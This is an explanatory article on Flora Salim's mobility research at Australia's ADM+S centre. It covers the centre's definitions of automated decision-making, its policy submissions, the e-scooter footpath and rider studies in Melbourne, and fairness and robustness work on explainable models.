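# Flora Salim's work on mobility and transport at the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society

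## What the centre means by responsible automated decision-making, and how Salim joined it

Flora Salim is a computer scientist at UNSW Sydney who builds machine-learning models of how people and vehicles move through cities. Since 2022 she has helped lead the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), an Australian research centre where computer scientists work with social scientists and lawyers. Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of software, from fixed rules to machine learning, to make decisions or influence the ones people make.

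City transport uses a lot of automated decision-making (ADM). In Women in Transport's *Professor Flora Salim*, a profile on a government site, Salim describes a model she built at RMIT University with the City of Melbourne, in a project separate from the ADM+S centre. The model forecasts how many people will be at different places in the city centre for each hour of the next fourteen days, and the council can use the forecasts to plan crowd management. *ADM+S submission to the Safe and responsible AI in Australia discussion paper* (Weatherall, Bednarz and colleagues, 2023), which the centre's researchers sent to the federal government, defines ADM as technology that "assists or replaces the judgement of human decision-makers". The model fits this definition because it shapes what council staff do, even though it doesn't make decisions for them. The submission's examples range from systems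 that make a final decision, through systems that recommend one to a person, to systems that automate part of the fact-finding, and the pedestrian forecast belongs near the fact-finding end.

The Australian Research Council (ARC), the federal agency for research grants, funds ADM+S, and RMIT hosts it in Melbourne. The centre began work in mid-2020. Its *Annual Report 2025* lists eight universities, 20 partner organisations and 230 members.

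The centre's current funding probably ends in 2027, though this is an inference from its start date and the length of its term. In the annual report, the directors describe a "seven-year research program". Seven years from the actual start run to mid-2027, while counting 2020 as the first calendar year makes 2026 the seventh. The later date fits better with ADM+S's current round of projects, which it dates 2024–2027 and places in the second half of the centre's life.

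ADM+S divides its research into four programs. Researchers in the Data program study how organisations collect, store, circulate and use the data that automated systems need. Those in the Machines program ask how values such as explanation, fairness and accountability should work in a system's design. The Institutions program covers law and regulation, courts, markets and technical standards. In the People program, anthropologists and sociologists study how people make, operate and reinvent these tools, and how inequality shapes their design and use.

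Four focus areas cut across the programs: news and media, mobilities, social services and health. ADM+S chose them partly because automated systems are already common there and because governments and communities have long pooled resources in these fields to manage large social risks. An untested system can therefore do damage inside an institution meant to protect people. Mobilities covers energy systems and migration services as well as public transport and navigation, and its projects include a docu-drama about ridesharing and a study of how data centres are cooled. Salim's transport research is one part of this area.

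### Responsible, ethical and inclusive

The centre describes good ADM as "responsible, ethical and inclusive", and the annual report defines each word in one line. Responsible decision-making is "informed and alive to its social consequences". Ethical decision-making follows clearly defined rules and principles. Inclusive decision-making engages the public and brings broad social benefits. These definitions state values but contain no threshold or test, so they can't be used to pass or fail the pedestrian forecast. However, all three words describe the decision-making rather than the model, so the decision-making is what is being judged.

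That choice follows from the centre's main theoretical claim that ADM systems are "not purely technological". ADM+S describes a system as consisting of the data, the machines that predict from the data, the institutions that set the rules, and the people who design, use and adapt the system or live with its results. In the forecasting example, sensors supply pedestrian counts, but only where someone has installed them. The model turns the counts into predictions, and the council decides who sees the predictions and what they may do with them. Staff then act on the predictions or ignore them, and people in the street live with the result. An analyst could measure the model's error exactly and still not know whether the council had used the forecast to time a crossing or to clear rough sleepers from a square.

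Accuracy still matters, and it also depends on conditions outside the model. Salim says in the Women in Transport profile that a transport model built in 2018 or 2019 will not necessarily work now, because many people never went back to the office five days a week.

In their submission, Weatherall and colleagues used a harsher case, the Robodebt scheme. The federal government averaged welfare recipients' yearly income across fortnights, compared the average with what they had reported, and demanded repayment of the difference. Weatherall and colleagues described the technology, which was basic and decades old, as "definitely not AI". Checking the software's arithmetic would not have revealed the fault, which was to treat an average as proof of what someone had earned in a particular fortnight and leave that person to disprove it. They argued that how an agency uses a technology, for what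 purpose and on whom, matters as much as what the technology is.

They gave another example of harm that an error rate would miss. A regulator might class the loss of a welfare payment as reversible because the agency can restore the money, but the recipient may have missed the rent and become homeless in the meantime. They also did not accept that problems can be reliably fixed by a human in the loop, a person who must review or approve what the system proposes. They warned that human oversight can sometimes increase a system's problems or hide them.

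This wider view makes responsibility harder to measure and to assign. An engineer can calculate a forecast's average error and compare it with a rival's, but no similar calculation shows whether a council was aware of the social consequences. And when data, machines, institutions and people all count as parts of the system, everyone involved can blame someone else's part. Before the centre's formula can guide people who build software, someone has to turn it into properties they can build and check, such as fairness between groups of users or explanations that withstand scrutiny. The Machines program, which Salim co-leads, is responsible for most of that work.

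The line between responsible AI and inclusive AI is less settled. In 2023 Weatherall and colleagues treated inclusion as part of responsibility, writing that responsible AI must also be inclusive, accountable and of real benefit. The annual report puts the two words side by side. Carlon and McCosker (2025) explain the difference most clearly, in *From Principles to Practice*. The framing is their own, not an official definition, although Anthony McCosker sits on the centre's executive committee.

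Carlon and McCosker write that responsible AI has come in two forms. One is a set of principles, such as fairness and privacy, which a company and its auditor may interpret differently. The other is a set of metrics and safeguards inside the technical system, which leaves out the setting where people use it. They consider both necessary but not sufficient. Inclusive AI adds the question of whether a community gains something it values, and whether its members take part from design through to governance. Carlon and McCosker would assess a system on its safety and accountability, the depth of community participation, the benefit to the community, and whether anyone can maintain and govern it over time. They accept refusal as a valid response. They also give a large role to intermediaries, such as libraries and digital mentors, who help people turn a technical feature into something useful.

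For example, a journey planner with equal error rates in every suburb might pass a fairness check and still do nothing for a passenger who cannot use the app. Carlon and McCosker developed their framework with community, humanitarian, health, legal and learning organisations, none of them a transport body. Whether the framework would work for roads and footpaths is an open question.

### What the centre asked governments to do

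The 2023 submission answered a consultation by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources on safe and responsible AI. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, led it, with 27 contributing authors including Salim. It includes a warning that not every contributor backs every point, so it is weak evidence of Salim's personal views.

Weatherall and colleagues asked the government to regulate activities, decisions and outcomes rather than a particular technology. They argued that rules for AI alone give firms a reason to claim that their systems are not AI, and said that experience with the New South Wales government's AI Assurance Framework already suggested this. Such rules would also not have covered Robodebt.

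They gave qualified support to risk-based regulation, in which a system's duties grow with the harm it could do. They worried that firms might not comply with a duty to identify and reduce risks unless they faced liability for harm and a credible threat of enforcement. In Australia, they noted, some harms from AI had no legal remedy. They also saw a problem in deciding who assigns the risk level, because a system's developer or user is often best placed to judge its dangers but has an incentive to understate them. They suggested that the government could require firms to publish some risk assessments, or could set default categories and leave firms to show that their system deserves a lower one.

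The centre kept returning to this text, and in May 2024 referred a parliamentary committee on the uptake of AI to it for the fuller argument (ADM+S, 2024). Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a chapter of a Senate committee report, cites the centre on the risk of bias in AI. The citation shows that committee members read the centre's evidence, but it doesn't show that they acted on it.

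The centre made a more specific request in early 2025, after the Attorney-General's Department had consulted on the government's own use of ADM. The response had seven authors, including Paul Henman, who leads the Machines program with Salim, but Salim was not one of them. According to ADM+S's *Call for a more comprehensive regulatory framework for automated decision-making* (2025), they wanted an independent body to monitor and enforce standards across government, and means of enforcement and accountability in the framework itself. They also wanted preventive controls and active monitoring, so that oversight would not depend on individual complaints. They asked for qualified transparency about the systems in use, and for transparency requirements when an agency acquires one.

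Weatherall and colleagues also complained that the government's approach centred on AI. That criticism is debatable, because the Attorney-General's Department, in *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024), counted any technology that automates the making of decisions as ADM. Its example was a computer program, which is broad enough to cover a simple spreadsheet rule. The department's definition may be narrower than the centre's for software that only advises, which includes much of the software used in transport planning. Weatherall and colleagues count a pedestrian forecast that a planner merely consults as ADM, but it is much less clear that such a forecast automates a decision-making process in the department's sense.

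In its reply, an update of 22 August 2025, the government's department reported more than 40 submissions and said it would use the feedback in carrying out recommendation 17.1 of the Robodebt royal commission. That recommendation called on the government to consider reforms to create a consistent framework for ADM in government services. The update contained no decision on an oversight body or on anything else the centre's authors had requested.

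### Salim's posts at the centre and at UNSW

Salim completed a doctorate in computer science at Monash University in 2009 and became a professor at RMIT, working on machine learning from sensor data. She joined ADM+S as an Associate Investigator, a rank below Chief Investigator. Dela Cruz (2022), in *Prof Flora Salim appointed to Chief Investigator at ADM+S*, lists her work in that role. She led Transparent Machines, a project on whether software's explanations of a model's output are robust and free of bias. She co-led a project on recommender systems (software that ranks options for a user) in which several parties have a stake in the ranking. She contributed to a project on routing systems that comply with regulation.

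In October 2022 ADM+S made Salim a Chief Investigator. She joined Henman, a sociologist who studies social policy, and Mark Sanderson, a specialist in search technology, in leading the Machines program. She also became co-leader of the transport and mobilities focus area with Sarah Pink, a design anthropologist at Monash. In both posts a computer scientist shares the lead with a social scientist, which fits the centre's theory of what an automated system is. Salim told Dela Cruz that she had already begun to plan joint work with Pink's team and hoped for a centre-wide effort on "the wicked problems in responsible AI and mobility data science".

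By then Salim had moved to UNSW. Campbell (2022), in *Prof Flora Salim appointed Cisco Chair in Digital Transport at UNSW*, reported the appointment in February 2022, and UNSW (2022) gave April as the start. UNSW presented the chair as part of a partnership with Cisco, the maker of networking equipment, for industry-led research on subjects such as transport modelling and planning routes for many vehicles. It did not say how much Cisco was contributing, although a later UNSW profile names the company among the funders of Salim's research. Salim said the partnership would give her access to datasets and platforms that academics can usually only wish for.

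The chair also linked Salim to Transport for NSW, the state's transport agency. She named it as a partner at the outset, and Dela Cruz described her as the interface between UNSW and Cisco, working closely with transport agencies in Australia and New Zealand, particularly Transport for NSW. These ties belong to her UNSW post, and the centre's 2025 annual report lists neither Cisco nor Transport for NSW among its partner organisations or key collaborators. The only carmaker in either group is Volvo.

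Salim still holds the centre posts. She sat on its executive committee in 2025, and her own website, which has entries for 2026, lists her as a Chief Investigator and co-lead of both the Machines program and the mobilities focus area. It is unclear whether she still holds the Cisco chair. The later UNSW profile and the Women in Transport profile, both undated, list it as current under the longer title of Digital Transport and AI. Her website omits it and lists a different UNSW role, Deputy Director (Engagement) of the UNSW AI Institute.

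The centre's most recent notice about Salim, *Professor Flora Salim named Fellow of the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences* (Nickels, 2026), does not mention the chair either. It reported on 1 October 2026 that the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering had elected her as one of 34 new Fellows. The academy cited her work on human-centric AI, which it described as systems designed to serve people and society better.

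## Setting a research agenda for transport with social scientists, 2022–2023

Salim described her plans for transport research at length in October 2022, the month the centre made her a Chief Investigator, on the ADM+S podcast *Automated Decision-Making in Transport and Mobilities* (2022). Daniel Angus, a professor of digital communication at Queensland University of Technology, interviewed her and Sarah Pink, who leads the focus area with her. Angus suggested that most people would think first of driverless cars. Salim said the subject was much bigger and began with everyday morning trips, such as getting to work or taking children to school, when a disruption can ruin the day.

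### Salim's questions about travellers

Salim said that transport engineers and operators had worked for decades with "one size fits all" policies that left the traveller out. She wanted more detailed predictions of who is travelling, which kind of transport they need and in what situation. Even an accurate forecast of the total number of passengers on a train line can lead to poor service for many of them, because a night-shift nurse and an office worker have different needs. She also wanted planners to treat a whole trip as one experience, even when it combines automated and ordinary transport.

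Salim also took a broader view of fairness than is usual in machine learning, where researchers often compare a model's errors across groups of people. She included access to the transport network, especially when floods, strikes or cancellations disrupt it. She said that state transport agencies had made equitable mobility a priority for the next five to ten years, and that a wet La Niña season was making floods more common. Angus gave the example of Brisbane, where recent floods had kept parents from collecting their children and cut off some hospitals. Salim argued that models should therefore cover how a network recovers and how people resume their planned journeys. This is hard to do with data alone, because models learn mostly from ordinary days and the events she described are missing from their training data.

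Salim also compared travel with web search, saying that search companies model what their users want very well but that the intent behind a trip is still a hard problem. One reason is that people put their aim into words when they search, whereas a GPS trace records only where they went, not why they went or which trips they gave up. Flexible work had made demand even harder to model.

She treated the placement of electric vehicle chargers as a prediction and optimisation problem, in which a planner predicts where drivers and bus operators will need power, then chooses sites that are convenient for them without overburdening the infrastructure. She also said her group was trying to measure how e-scooter apps, each of which directs riders only to its own company's scooters, affect shared streets.

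All of this depends on mobility data, which Salim called some of the most sensitive data because it can reveal a great deal about a person's life. But she pointed out that Google already knows the whereabouts of people who plan trips with its maps. She wanted to discuss what good the data could do if someone handled privacy and governance properly. That is a demanding condition, and she did not explain in the podcast how to meet it.

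### Pink's starting point, and a disrupted school run

Pink trained as an anthropologist and documentary filmmaker, and distrusts forecasts about transport. She told Angus that the industry goes through cycles of hype in which a promised technology gradually fades and another replaces it as the answer to society's problems. Her team had planned to study self-driving cars on a road around Gothenburg in Sweden in 2020, but the cars never appeared. She thought the next candidate was mobility as a service, an app through which people plan, book and pay for several kinds of transport. In 2022 she could find no coherent working example. Since she began this research in 2014, the industry had kept promising safer roads, lower carbon emissions and more comfort.

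Pink's alternative is to find out what people want and need, and what might upset their plans, before designing anything. Her work on charging shows how this could change one of Salim's problems. In a separate project on household energy, Pink and Yolande Strengers, an associate investigator at the centre, found that most people would like to charge an electric car at home in the garage. They want to control when it charges and know that it is ready if they need it suddenly. A planner who ignored this could choose sites to meet a demand for charging away from home that most drivers do not have. But the planner could not use this finding to work out how many chargers to build for people who have no garage.

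Both researchers used the school run as an example, and it shows what each method can do. Suppose a mother usually takes her son to school by bus and then catches a train to work. One morning a flood closes the railway, and the boy wakes up with a fever.

An analyst using Salim's methods would have ticket records, traffic counts and perhaps phone locations, and could use them to estimate how many people the closure had stranded, which suburbs had lost access and which replacement bus would restore the most trips. But the mother would appear only as a missing journey, just like someone who had decided to work from home. If she had set out and then turned back when the school rang, the analyst would see the detour without knowing why she made it.

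An ethnographer on Pink's team could learn the reason by talking to the mother or travelling with her. Perhaps the grandmother who usually helps lives beyond the flooded line, and the mother will not go anywhere she cannot quickly get back from. A faster route to the office would not help her that day. But the ethnographer would not know how many other families were in the same position or where to send ten spare buses.

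The two methods can also inform each other. Interviews could prompt the analyst to look for chains of short trips between home, school and a clinic, and the records would then show how common these chains are. But combining the methods makes Salim's condition about privacy and governance harder to meet, because a trace detailed enough to distinguish a day at home with a sick child from a day of working at home also reveals where the child goes to school and when the family sees a doctor.

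### Two studies of what the industry expects

Pink's claim about repeated promises came from the first of two scoping studies the centre published on automated transport. Emma Quilty, then a researcher in Pink's laboratory at Monash, was the lead author of both. Salim did not write either study, and the centre's web page for the parent project, *Future Automated Mobilities*, does not list her in the research team.

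For the first study, Quilty, Pink, Thao Phan and Jeni Lee analysed the content of 60 industry and policy reports from 2015 to 2021. According to InnovationAus, a technology news site, 46 of the reports were specifically about Australia and 14 were international. Eleven came from Australian governments. Five claims recur across the reports: automated vehicles will improve safety, reduce congestion, widen access, make communities more sustainable and resilient, and make travel more convenient. Quilty and colleagues urged caution about all five. Their method can show how often people in the industry make these claims and whom they leave out, but not whether the claims are true.

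The researchers drew three characters to represent the passengers that the industry seems to have in mind. Pod Man is an able-bodied professional, often male, who rides alone and uses his commute for extra work. Family Man sits in the front and gives orders to a digital assistant while his wife looks after the children. Student Man is young, good with apps and the ideal customer for mobility as a service. Quilty told InnovationAus that planners design travel around employment, whereas women are more likely to make several short trips to care for others, often on foot or by public transport.

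Quilty (2025) later developed the argument in *The problem with Pod Man*, a journal article based on the same kind of evidence, a content analysis of sixty industry reports. Quilty argued that earlier researchers had concentrated on promotional images of automated vehicles and that the ideas in industry reports deserve equal attention.

Part of her criticism also applies to computer scientists. In the first study she objected to treating transport as a set of "neatly defined problems with definite and computable solutions". Salim's charger question nearly fits that description, and Salim's wish for journeys "as seamless as possible" resembles the convenience that the industry promises. The criticism applies less to Salim's questions about floods and access, though even there someone has to decide whose trips matter most before a computer can work out how to restore them.

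For the second study, reported in *Automated Decision-Making for Future Transport Mobilities*, Quilty and Pink (2023) interviewed 24 people for about an hour each, mostly by video. Six worked in government, five for peak bodies (industry or advocacy associations), five for technology providers and three for consultancies. The other five came from research centres, a carmaker, a mining company and a not-for-profit. The researchers then sorted the transcripts by theme, using categories from their interview questions.

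All but two of the 24 were optimistic about automated decision-making in transport, and most thought it inevitable, but more than half worried that the industry had oversold the benefits. One project manager recalled a prediction, in a graph from 2015, that more than 40% of vehicles on the road would be autonomous by 2021. Ten people raised privacy as a problem. The centre's main term evidently meant little to many of the people the centre hoped to influence. Only one offered a definition of automated decision-making, and a participant from the carmaker needed a reminder of what the initials stood for.

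These numbers come from a small and probably sympathetic group. Quilty and Pink recruited participants from organisations with a professional interest in transport, using snowball sampling, in which people already in a study suggest others. They did not interview people as passengers. They also chose not to criticise what participants told them, so the optimism in the study reflects the industry's views.

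Some remarks bear directly on Salim's questions. An executive in a state transport department said that the government, unlike Google, did not understand the first and last mile of people's journeys, the stretch between a station and the door. She wanted that data to predict trips and help people make better choices, but admitted that collecting it was "a bit Big Brother". A graduate transport planner thought families would benefit because a driverless car could bring children home from school without a parent. That would solve the transport problem in the disrupted school run, but the boy with a fever would still need an adult at home. The same planner had found in earlier research that people were less willing to use an autonomous bus if it had no conductor.

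### Films and a symposium

The centre's filmmakers worked with some of the people whom Quilty thought the industry had overlooked. In 2021 Jeni Lee filmed the commutes of two blind people and one deaf person, and made a short film of each. The centre's project page, *Flight Paths, Freeways and Railroads*, credits Lee, Pink, Phan and Quilty, but not Salim.

Dela Cruz (2022) introduced the participants in *ADM+S documentary ‘Flightpaths, Freeways and Railroads’ to be broadcast on SBS*. Micaela Schmidt, a blind access consultant, travels around Albury-Wodonga with her guide dog. Brenton Lillecrapp is a learning mentor in Adelaide. Orhan Karagoz, an anthropologist in Melbourne, tries out navigation apps with a trainer from Vision Australia, a charity for people who are blind or have low vision. Lee told Dela Cruz that people in any community are best placed to identify their challenges and devise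 solutions. Designers can learn from three commutes about a barrier they had not thought to measure, though not how common it is. SBS, a national public broadcaster, scheduled the films for 13 October 2022.

Lee also made a film with three neurodiverse artists and an art therapist. In the workshops described in ADM+S's *Highway to the Sky*, the artists used collage and dance to explore how automated travel might feel. They considered what they would like to automate and what they would rather not, a choice the industry tends to rule out when it talks about automation as inevitable.

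A symposium at RMIT on 20 and 21 October 2022, subtitled "Towards hope, justice, and care", brought the two approaches together in public. The organisers asked what could go wrong with a mobility system built around automated decisions, what could go right, and where and with whom researchers should design and test one. In *Future Automated Mobilities*, Nickels (2022) announced speakers from Volvo Cars, the National Transport Commission, a charity for the safe transport of children with disabilities, and Cisco, the company behind Salim's chair at UNSW. Pink told Nickels that for automation to be safe and trusted, social scientists and technical researchers would have to plan it together with industry, government and not-for-profits.

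Salim chaired a panel there on using mobility data for good. Daniele Quercia of Nokia Bell Labs and King's College London was on it, and Salim had described his interest to Angus as finding a traveller a "happy route" to work instead of just the shortest one. Mandi Mees of the National Transport Commission had used data to inform the design of personal mobility vehicles, and Andry Rakotonirainy of Queensland University of Technology had helped lead a trial of autonomous vehicles. The panel's published description, *Doing Good with Mobility Data* (2022), includes the question "good for whom?". Privacy rules alone aren't enough to answer it, because an app that sends thousands of walkers down a pleasant back street may please them but annoy the residents.

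### From transport to energy and migration

In 2022 the centre called the focus area "Transport & Mobilities", and most of the work concerned vehicles and their passengers. The scope had grown by April 2024. In *2024 ADM+S Symposium*, Nickels (2024) invited papers for an event that would "open up our Mobilities agenda", and the topics now included drones, waste trucks, logistics workers, surveillance technology and migration.

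Salim and Pink led that symposium at UNSW in October 2024. Salim told ADM+S (2024) that each session combined social science and technical papers on the same theme and ended with a joint discussion. The area's leaders were thus still pairing the two disciplines, as they had in 2022, though the area now covered more subjects. One prize-winning poster, by Lihuan Li of UNSW, was about electric vehicle charging in New South Wales, the problem Salim had raised in the podcast.

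The area now also includes energy, which is closely tied to transport because where electric cars charge affects the electricity supply. Migration is less closely related, because the software used may affect whether a person can enter or stay in a country, as well as how they travel. The ADM+S list of mobilities projects also includes one on insurance pricing, so a project's inclusion is not evidence that Salim worked on it.

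## Measuring e-scooters and testing fair models, 2022–2025

The single-company scooter apps that Salim discussed in 2022 also affect cyclists, who share lanes with riders, and pedestrians, who walk around parked scooters. Yet an app can succeed for its owner without accounting for either group. In the ADM+S podcast, Salim suggested that pressure on shared lanes sends some riders onto footpaths. She also saw a possible benefit in scooters bringing people to parts of a city they rarely visit.

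The centre took up this problem in CARES (Considerate and Accurate Recommender System). According to ADM+S's *Considerate and Accurate Multi-party Recommender Systems for Constrained Resources*, the project aims to share limited resources equitably and to improve life for "non-users" as well as users. Suppose a footpath outside a station has room for five parked scooters and eight are already there. Two competing apps would each have little reason to send the next rider around the corner to park. A considerate system would weigh the rider's extra walk against the obstruction, but someone would first have to decide how many metres of walking a clear footpath is worth. The project planned to evaluate its system with methods from social science and behavioural economics as well as computer science.

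Mark Sanderson leads CARES, and Salim is one of its Chief Investigators. Only one of the four publications that ADM+S lists for the project is about scooters. The project advertised a user study for people who listen to music on Spotify.

### Where Melbourne's scooters stood

Melbourne began a trial of shared e-scooters on 1 February 2022. The two companies, Lime and Neuron, started with 750 scooters each and later added more. In *Are footpaths encroached by shared e-scooters?*, Kegalle, Hettiachchi and colleagues (2023) studied where people used the scooters. Hiruni Kegalle was a student at RMIT, and Salim and Sanderson were among the co-authors. The ARC funded the work through the centre's grant, Lime gave access to its data, and the City of Melbourne gave initial advice.

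Lime's data feed listed every scooter available for hire, with an ID, a position and a battery level. The researchers wrote a script that read the feed once a minute from 1 August to 30 October 2022. If a scooter disappeared from the list and reappeared three minutes later, they inferred that someone had ridden it. They counted 175,609 trip starts and 180,373 trip ends this way.

They first asked what kinds of places have many trips. They divided the study area into 350 small statistical areas and calculated each one's trip density, the number of trips starting there per square kilometre. They then built four models to predict that density from population, age, car ownership, family type, land use and public transport stops. The models were a negative binomial regression (a standard method for counts), a support vector regression, a neural network and a random forest, which averages the predictions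 of many decision trees. They trained each model on 70% of the areas and tested it on the rest.

The random forest did best on three of the four error measures, but its predictions were still off by about 7,700 trips per square kilometre on average, compared with a mean of about 17,900. It relied most on population density, then on the share of residents who own a motor vehicle. Areas with more car owners had fewer scooter trips, which Kegalle and colleagues took as a sign that drivers resist switching to other ways of travelling. The data can't establish this, because areas where few people own cars may also have more students, more visitors or less parking, and the feed contained no information about who was riding.

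A second set of models predicted the number of trips in each hour. In the random forest, humidity was a more useful predictor than rain. The data covered only late winter to mid-spring, with no hour warmer than 23°C, so this result may not hold in summer.

For the footpath question, the researchers drew buffers, or strips of a fixed width, around the footpaths, cycle lanes and paths shared by cyclists and pedestrians on the council's maps. They counted the trip starts and ends on each path, within 5 metres of it, and between 5 and 10 metres away. About 27% of trips started on a footpath and about 29% ended on one. Roughly another 25% of starts and ends were within 5 metres of a footpath. No more than 1.6% of starts or ends were on a cycle lane, and no more than 1% were on a shared path.

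Footpaths cover much more of the city than cycle lanes, so a scooter left at random is more likely to be on a footpath, which weakens the contrast between the two. Kegalle and colleagues recognised this and compared each path with the strips beside it instead of comparing the types of path directly. They found that footpaths had more trip starts and ends on the path itself than in either strip, while cycle lanes and shared paths had fewer. This is better evidence that riders favour footpaths for parking, although the strips also differ in size and some of the ground beside footpaths has buildings on it.

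Location error is a bigger problem. A satellite position can be off by several metres, especially between tall buildings, and many footpaths are only a few metres wide. Kegalle and colleagues did not estimate the error. If every scooter recorded within 5 metres of a footpath was actually on it, the share on footpaths would be over half. Counting scooters as on a footpath when they were actually beside it would mean the true share was below 27%.

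Lime gave each scooter a new ID every 15 minutes for data security, so the researchers couldn't match the start of a ride with its end or work out the route between them. They analysed starts and ends separately, in 15-minute blocks, and concluded that the ID changes did not affect their results. That is reasonable for a count of where scooters are parked. But the method could also count a worker moving a scooter as a rider's trip, because a scooter might leave the list when a worker collects it and return when the worker puts it back. There are 4,764 more ends than starts, which suggests that some of the inferred trips were not complete rides. Journeys across the edge of the study area could account for part of the gap.

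The two footpath figures are also not independent, because a scooter usually starts its next trip where the last rider left it. Both describe where one company's scooters were parked over three months. A scooter against a wall counts the same as one lying across the path, so the figures don't show how often scooters blocked pedestrians. They also don't show how many people rode on footpaths, which was part of Salim's concern. The researchers had no data from Neuron, so they couldn't test whether competition between the two apps made the problem worse.

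### What riders did on a path, a lane and a road

In Kegalle's next study, *Watch Out! E-scooter Coming Through!* (Kegalle, Hettiachchi and colleagues, 2025), 13 men and 10 women, all under 55, rode an e-scooter twice along a set route in Melbourne. Nine already rode scooters two or three days a week, and the other 14 rarely did. Each wore eye-tracking glasses and a 360-degree helmet camera, and a small computer on the scooter recorded speed. A researcher wearing a chest camera followed on a second scooter.

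The route took riders along a path shared with pedestrians and cyclists, then a cycle lane separate from the cars, then a road with parked and moving vehicles. All the scooters had a speed limit of 20 km/h. The researchers measured speed and used an algorithm to find when it changed markedly. They also counted fixations, the brief pauses when the eyes rest on one thing. Equipment failures left them with usable speed data from 19 riders and eye data from 14.

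| Average measured by Kegalle and colleagues | Shared path | Cycle lane | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (km/h) | 16.7 | 18.1 | 17.1 |
| Marked changes of speed per rider | 7.9 | 4.3 | 10.2 |
| Fixations per km | 455 | 460 | 545 |
| Length of a fixation (milliseconds) | 372 | 332 | 295 |
| Pedestrians encountered per km | 31.1 | 4.2 | 17.1 |
| Motor vehicles encountered per km | 71.8 | 83.7 | 187.2 |

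Riders went fastest and most steadily in the cycle lane. On the road they looked at more things and spent less time on each, as one would expect of people watching for hazards. Kegalle and colleagues concluded that the best place for scooters is a cycle lane separate from both cars and pedestrians.

The speed data support this only partly. The difference between the cycle lane and the shared path was statistically significant, but for the cycle lane and the road, the paper reports a significant test result in one sentence and no significant difference in the next. The second sentence was probably meant to compare the shared path with the road. The researchers also counted speed changes per rider, not per kilometre, so a longer stretch would tend to produce more of them. The road had three stop signs, a roundabout and a pedestrian crossing, and a road without them might have given a much smoother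 ride.

The eye data are even weaker. Riders made significantly more fixations when riding on the road than on the shared path, but neither how widely they looked around nor how much they moved their heads differed significantly between the three settings. The abstract nevertheless lists "the least head movements" among the reasons to favour cycle lanes.

The video showed behaviour that a data feed would not record. On the shared path, riders rang their bells, called out or swerved onto the grass to get around groups of people, and many pedestrians stepped aside. At the crossing, one pedestrian waited until a scooter had almost stopped, then held up a hand to halt it. Cyclists often overtook the scooters, but no scooter overtook a cyclist in the cycle lane. Kegalle and colleagues attributed this to the speed cap, but cited an average cycling speed of 40 to 50 km/h in the city's lanes, which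 is implausible for ordinary cyclists. They also noted that most shared scooters have no indicator lights, and that riders may lose control if they take a hand off the handlebars to signal a turn.

The team tried using software to identify what riders were looking at, but it found only about 10% of the pedestrians and 15% of the cars, so two researchers labelled the fixations by hand.

For safety, the researchers chose a route around parkland and gave riders high-visibility jackets, which may have made other people more careful. Four riders also went out during a local event that roughly doubled the number of pedestrians on the shared path. The researchers have not tested busy city streets, where conflict over footpaths is likely to be worst.

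This study also received money from the centre's ARC grant. Lime supplied the scooters, so both studies had help from a company with an interest in the outcome, although neither paper mentions funding from it. ADM+S does not list the rider study among the CARES publications. Neither study tested a recommender system, so the multi-party app that CARES promised has still not been tested with scooters.

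### Melbourne turns against shared scooters

Melbourne's council reportedly ended the scooter companies' contracts in August 2024, seven months before the rider study appeared. By August 2026 it had banned shared e-bikes too. Buning and Pojani (2026) described the ban in *Can Melbourne break its cycle of failed e-mobility sharing schemes?* as the latest in a series of rushed decisions, made while more people than ever were riding e-bikes and e-scooters.

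Neither scooter paper contains evidence that the research influenced the council. The council helped with the first study by giving Kegalle and colleagues early advice, but this does not show that it acted on the findings. The researchers had recommended better infrastructure and limits on parking, which are measures for improving a scheme rather than closing it.

### Transparent Machines and fairness that lasts

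CARES needs a definition of a fair allocation, and the people affected need a way to question it. Salim's project on explanations and bias, whose team included Sanderson, Henman and Angus, covers both problems. According to ADM+S's *Transparent Machines*, the bias may come from a model's training data or from a simulation its developers built for a particular purpose, and people should be able to act on the explanations.

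Suppose a railway closes one evening and the operator has a limited number of taxis. A model scores each passenger from 0 to 1 on how likely they are to be stranded, and the operator sends a taxi to everyone who scores at least 0.5. The model identifies 80 of the 100 passengers who are actually stranded in the eastern suburbs, but only 60 of the 100 in the western suburbs.

Group fairness means that a model treats groups alike by some chosen measure. If the measure is the share of stranded passengers who get a taxi, this model fails by 20 percentage points. Another measure, equalised odds, also requires the groups to have the same rate of false alarms, meaning taxis sent to people who could have got home without one. The operator could close the 20-point gap by lowering the western threshold to 0.4, if 80 stranded western passengers then got taxis.

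But a passenger who scores 0.45 would now get a taxi in the west and not in the east. The operator would have made the groups more equal by treating two people with the same score differently. Edward Small, an RMIT doctoral student on the project, and his colleagues examined this tension in a 2023 conference paper, *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds*.

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for a decision to change. The refused passenger might learn that she would have got a taxi if the last bus had already gone, or if she had been waiting at the next station, 900 metres away. Both statements could be true, but she can't control when the bus leaves, and walking to the next station could make her miss it, or may be impossible if she uses a wheelchair.

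Salim's team wanted to measure that kind of opportunity cost, which is what someone gives up by following one explanation instead of another. They also wanted explanations that fit both the data and the model's behaviour near the case in question. They planned an online study of how well different audiences understand the explanations. Researchers on another ADM+S project warn that some explanations give people little they can use.

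Most of this research was not about transport. The publications listed for Transparent Machines include studies of deaths in hospital and of donations after the 2019–2020 bushfires. The methods could apply to taxi allocation or a scooter app, but they would need testing in those settings.

The operator also needs to know whether the repair will last. Suppose a fault in the western ticket readers lowers every score there by 0.05. Stranded passengers who had scored just above 0.4 now fall below the threshold, and the gap reopens even though the model has not changed. Small, Shao and colleagues (2022) addressed this problem in *How Robust is your Fair Model?*, which examines the robustness of different strategies for making models fair. Salim and Jeffrey Chan were co-authors, and ADM+S lists the work under both CARES and Transparent Machines. The team revised the paper until May 2024, and it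 was published in *Data Mining and Knowledge Discovery* in 2025.

Other researchers have found that enforcing fairness can make a model easier to fool. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) showed this in experiments on models that classify images, where someone makes small changes to an input to deceive the model. It explains the effect by the distance between a case and the decision boundary, the line where the model's answer changes. In the taxi example, a passenger who scores 0.41 against a threshold of 0.4 is so close to the boundary that a slight change in the data can lose her the taxi. The paper also proposes a way to balance accuracy, fairness and robustness.

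*On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) reports tests of eight everyday practices that developers follow, such as leaving certain attributes out of the training data, choosing particular settings and correcting a model's output afterwards. For six tasks, the researchers slightly changed the assumed causes and effects behind the data, then checked whether each practice still worked. In most cases the practices were not robust.

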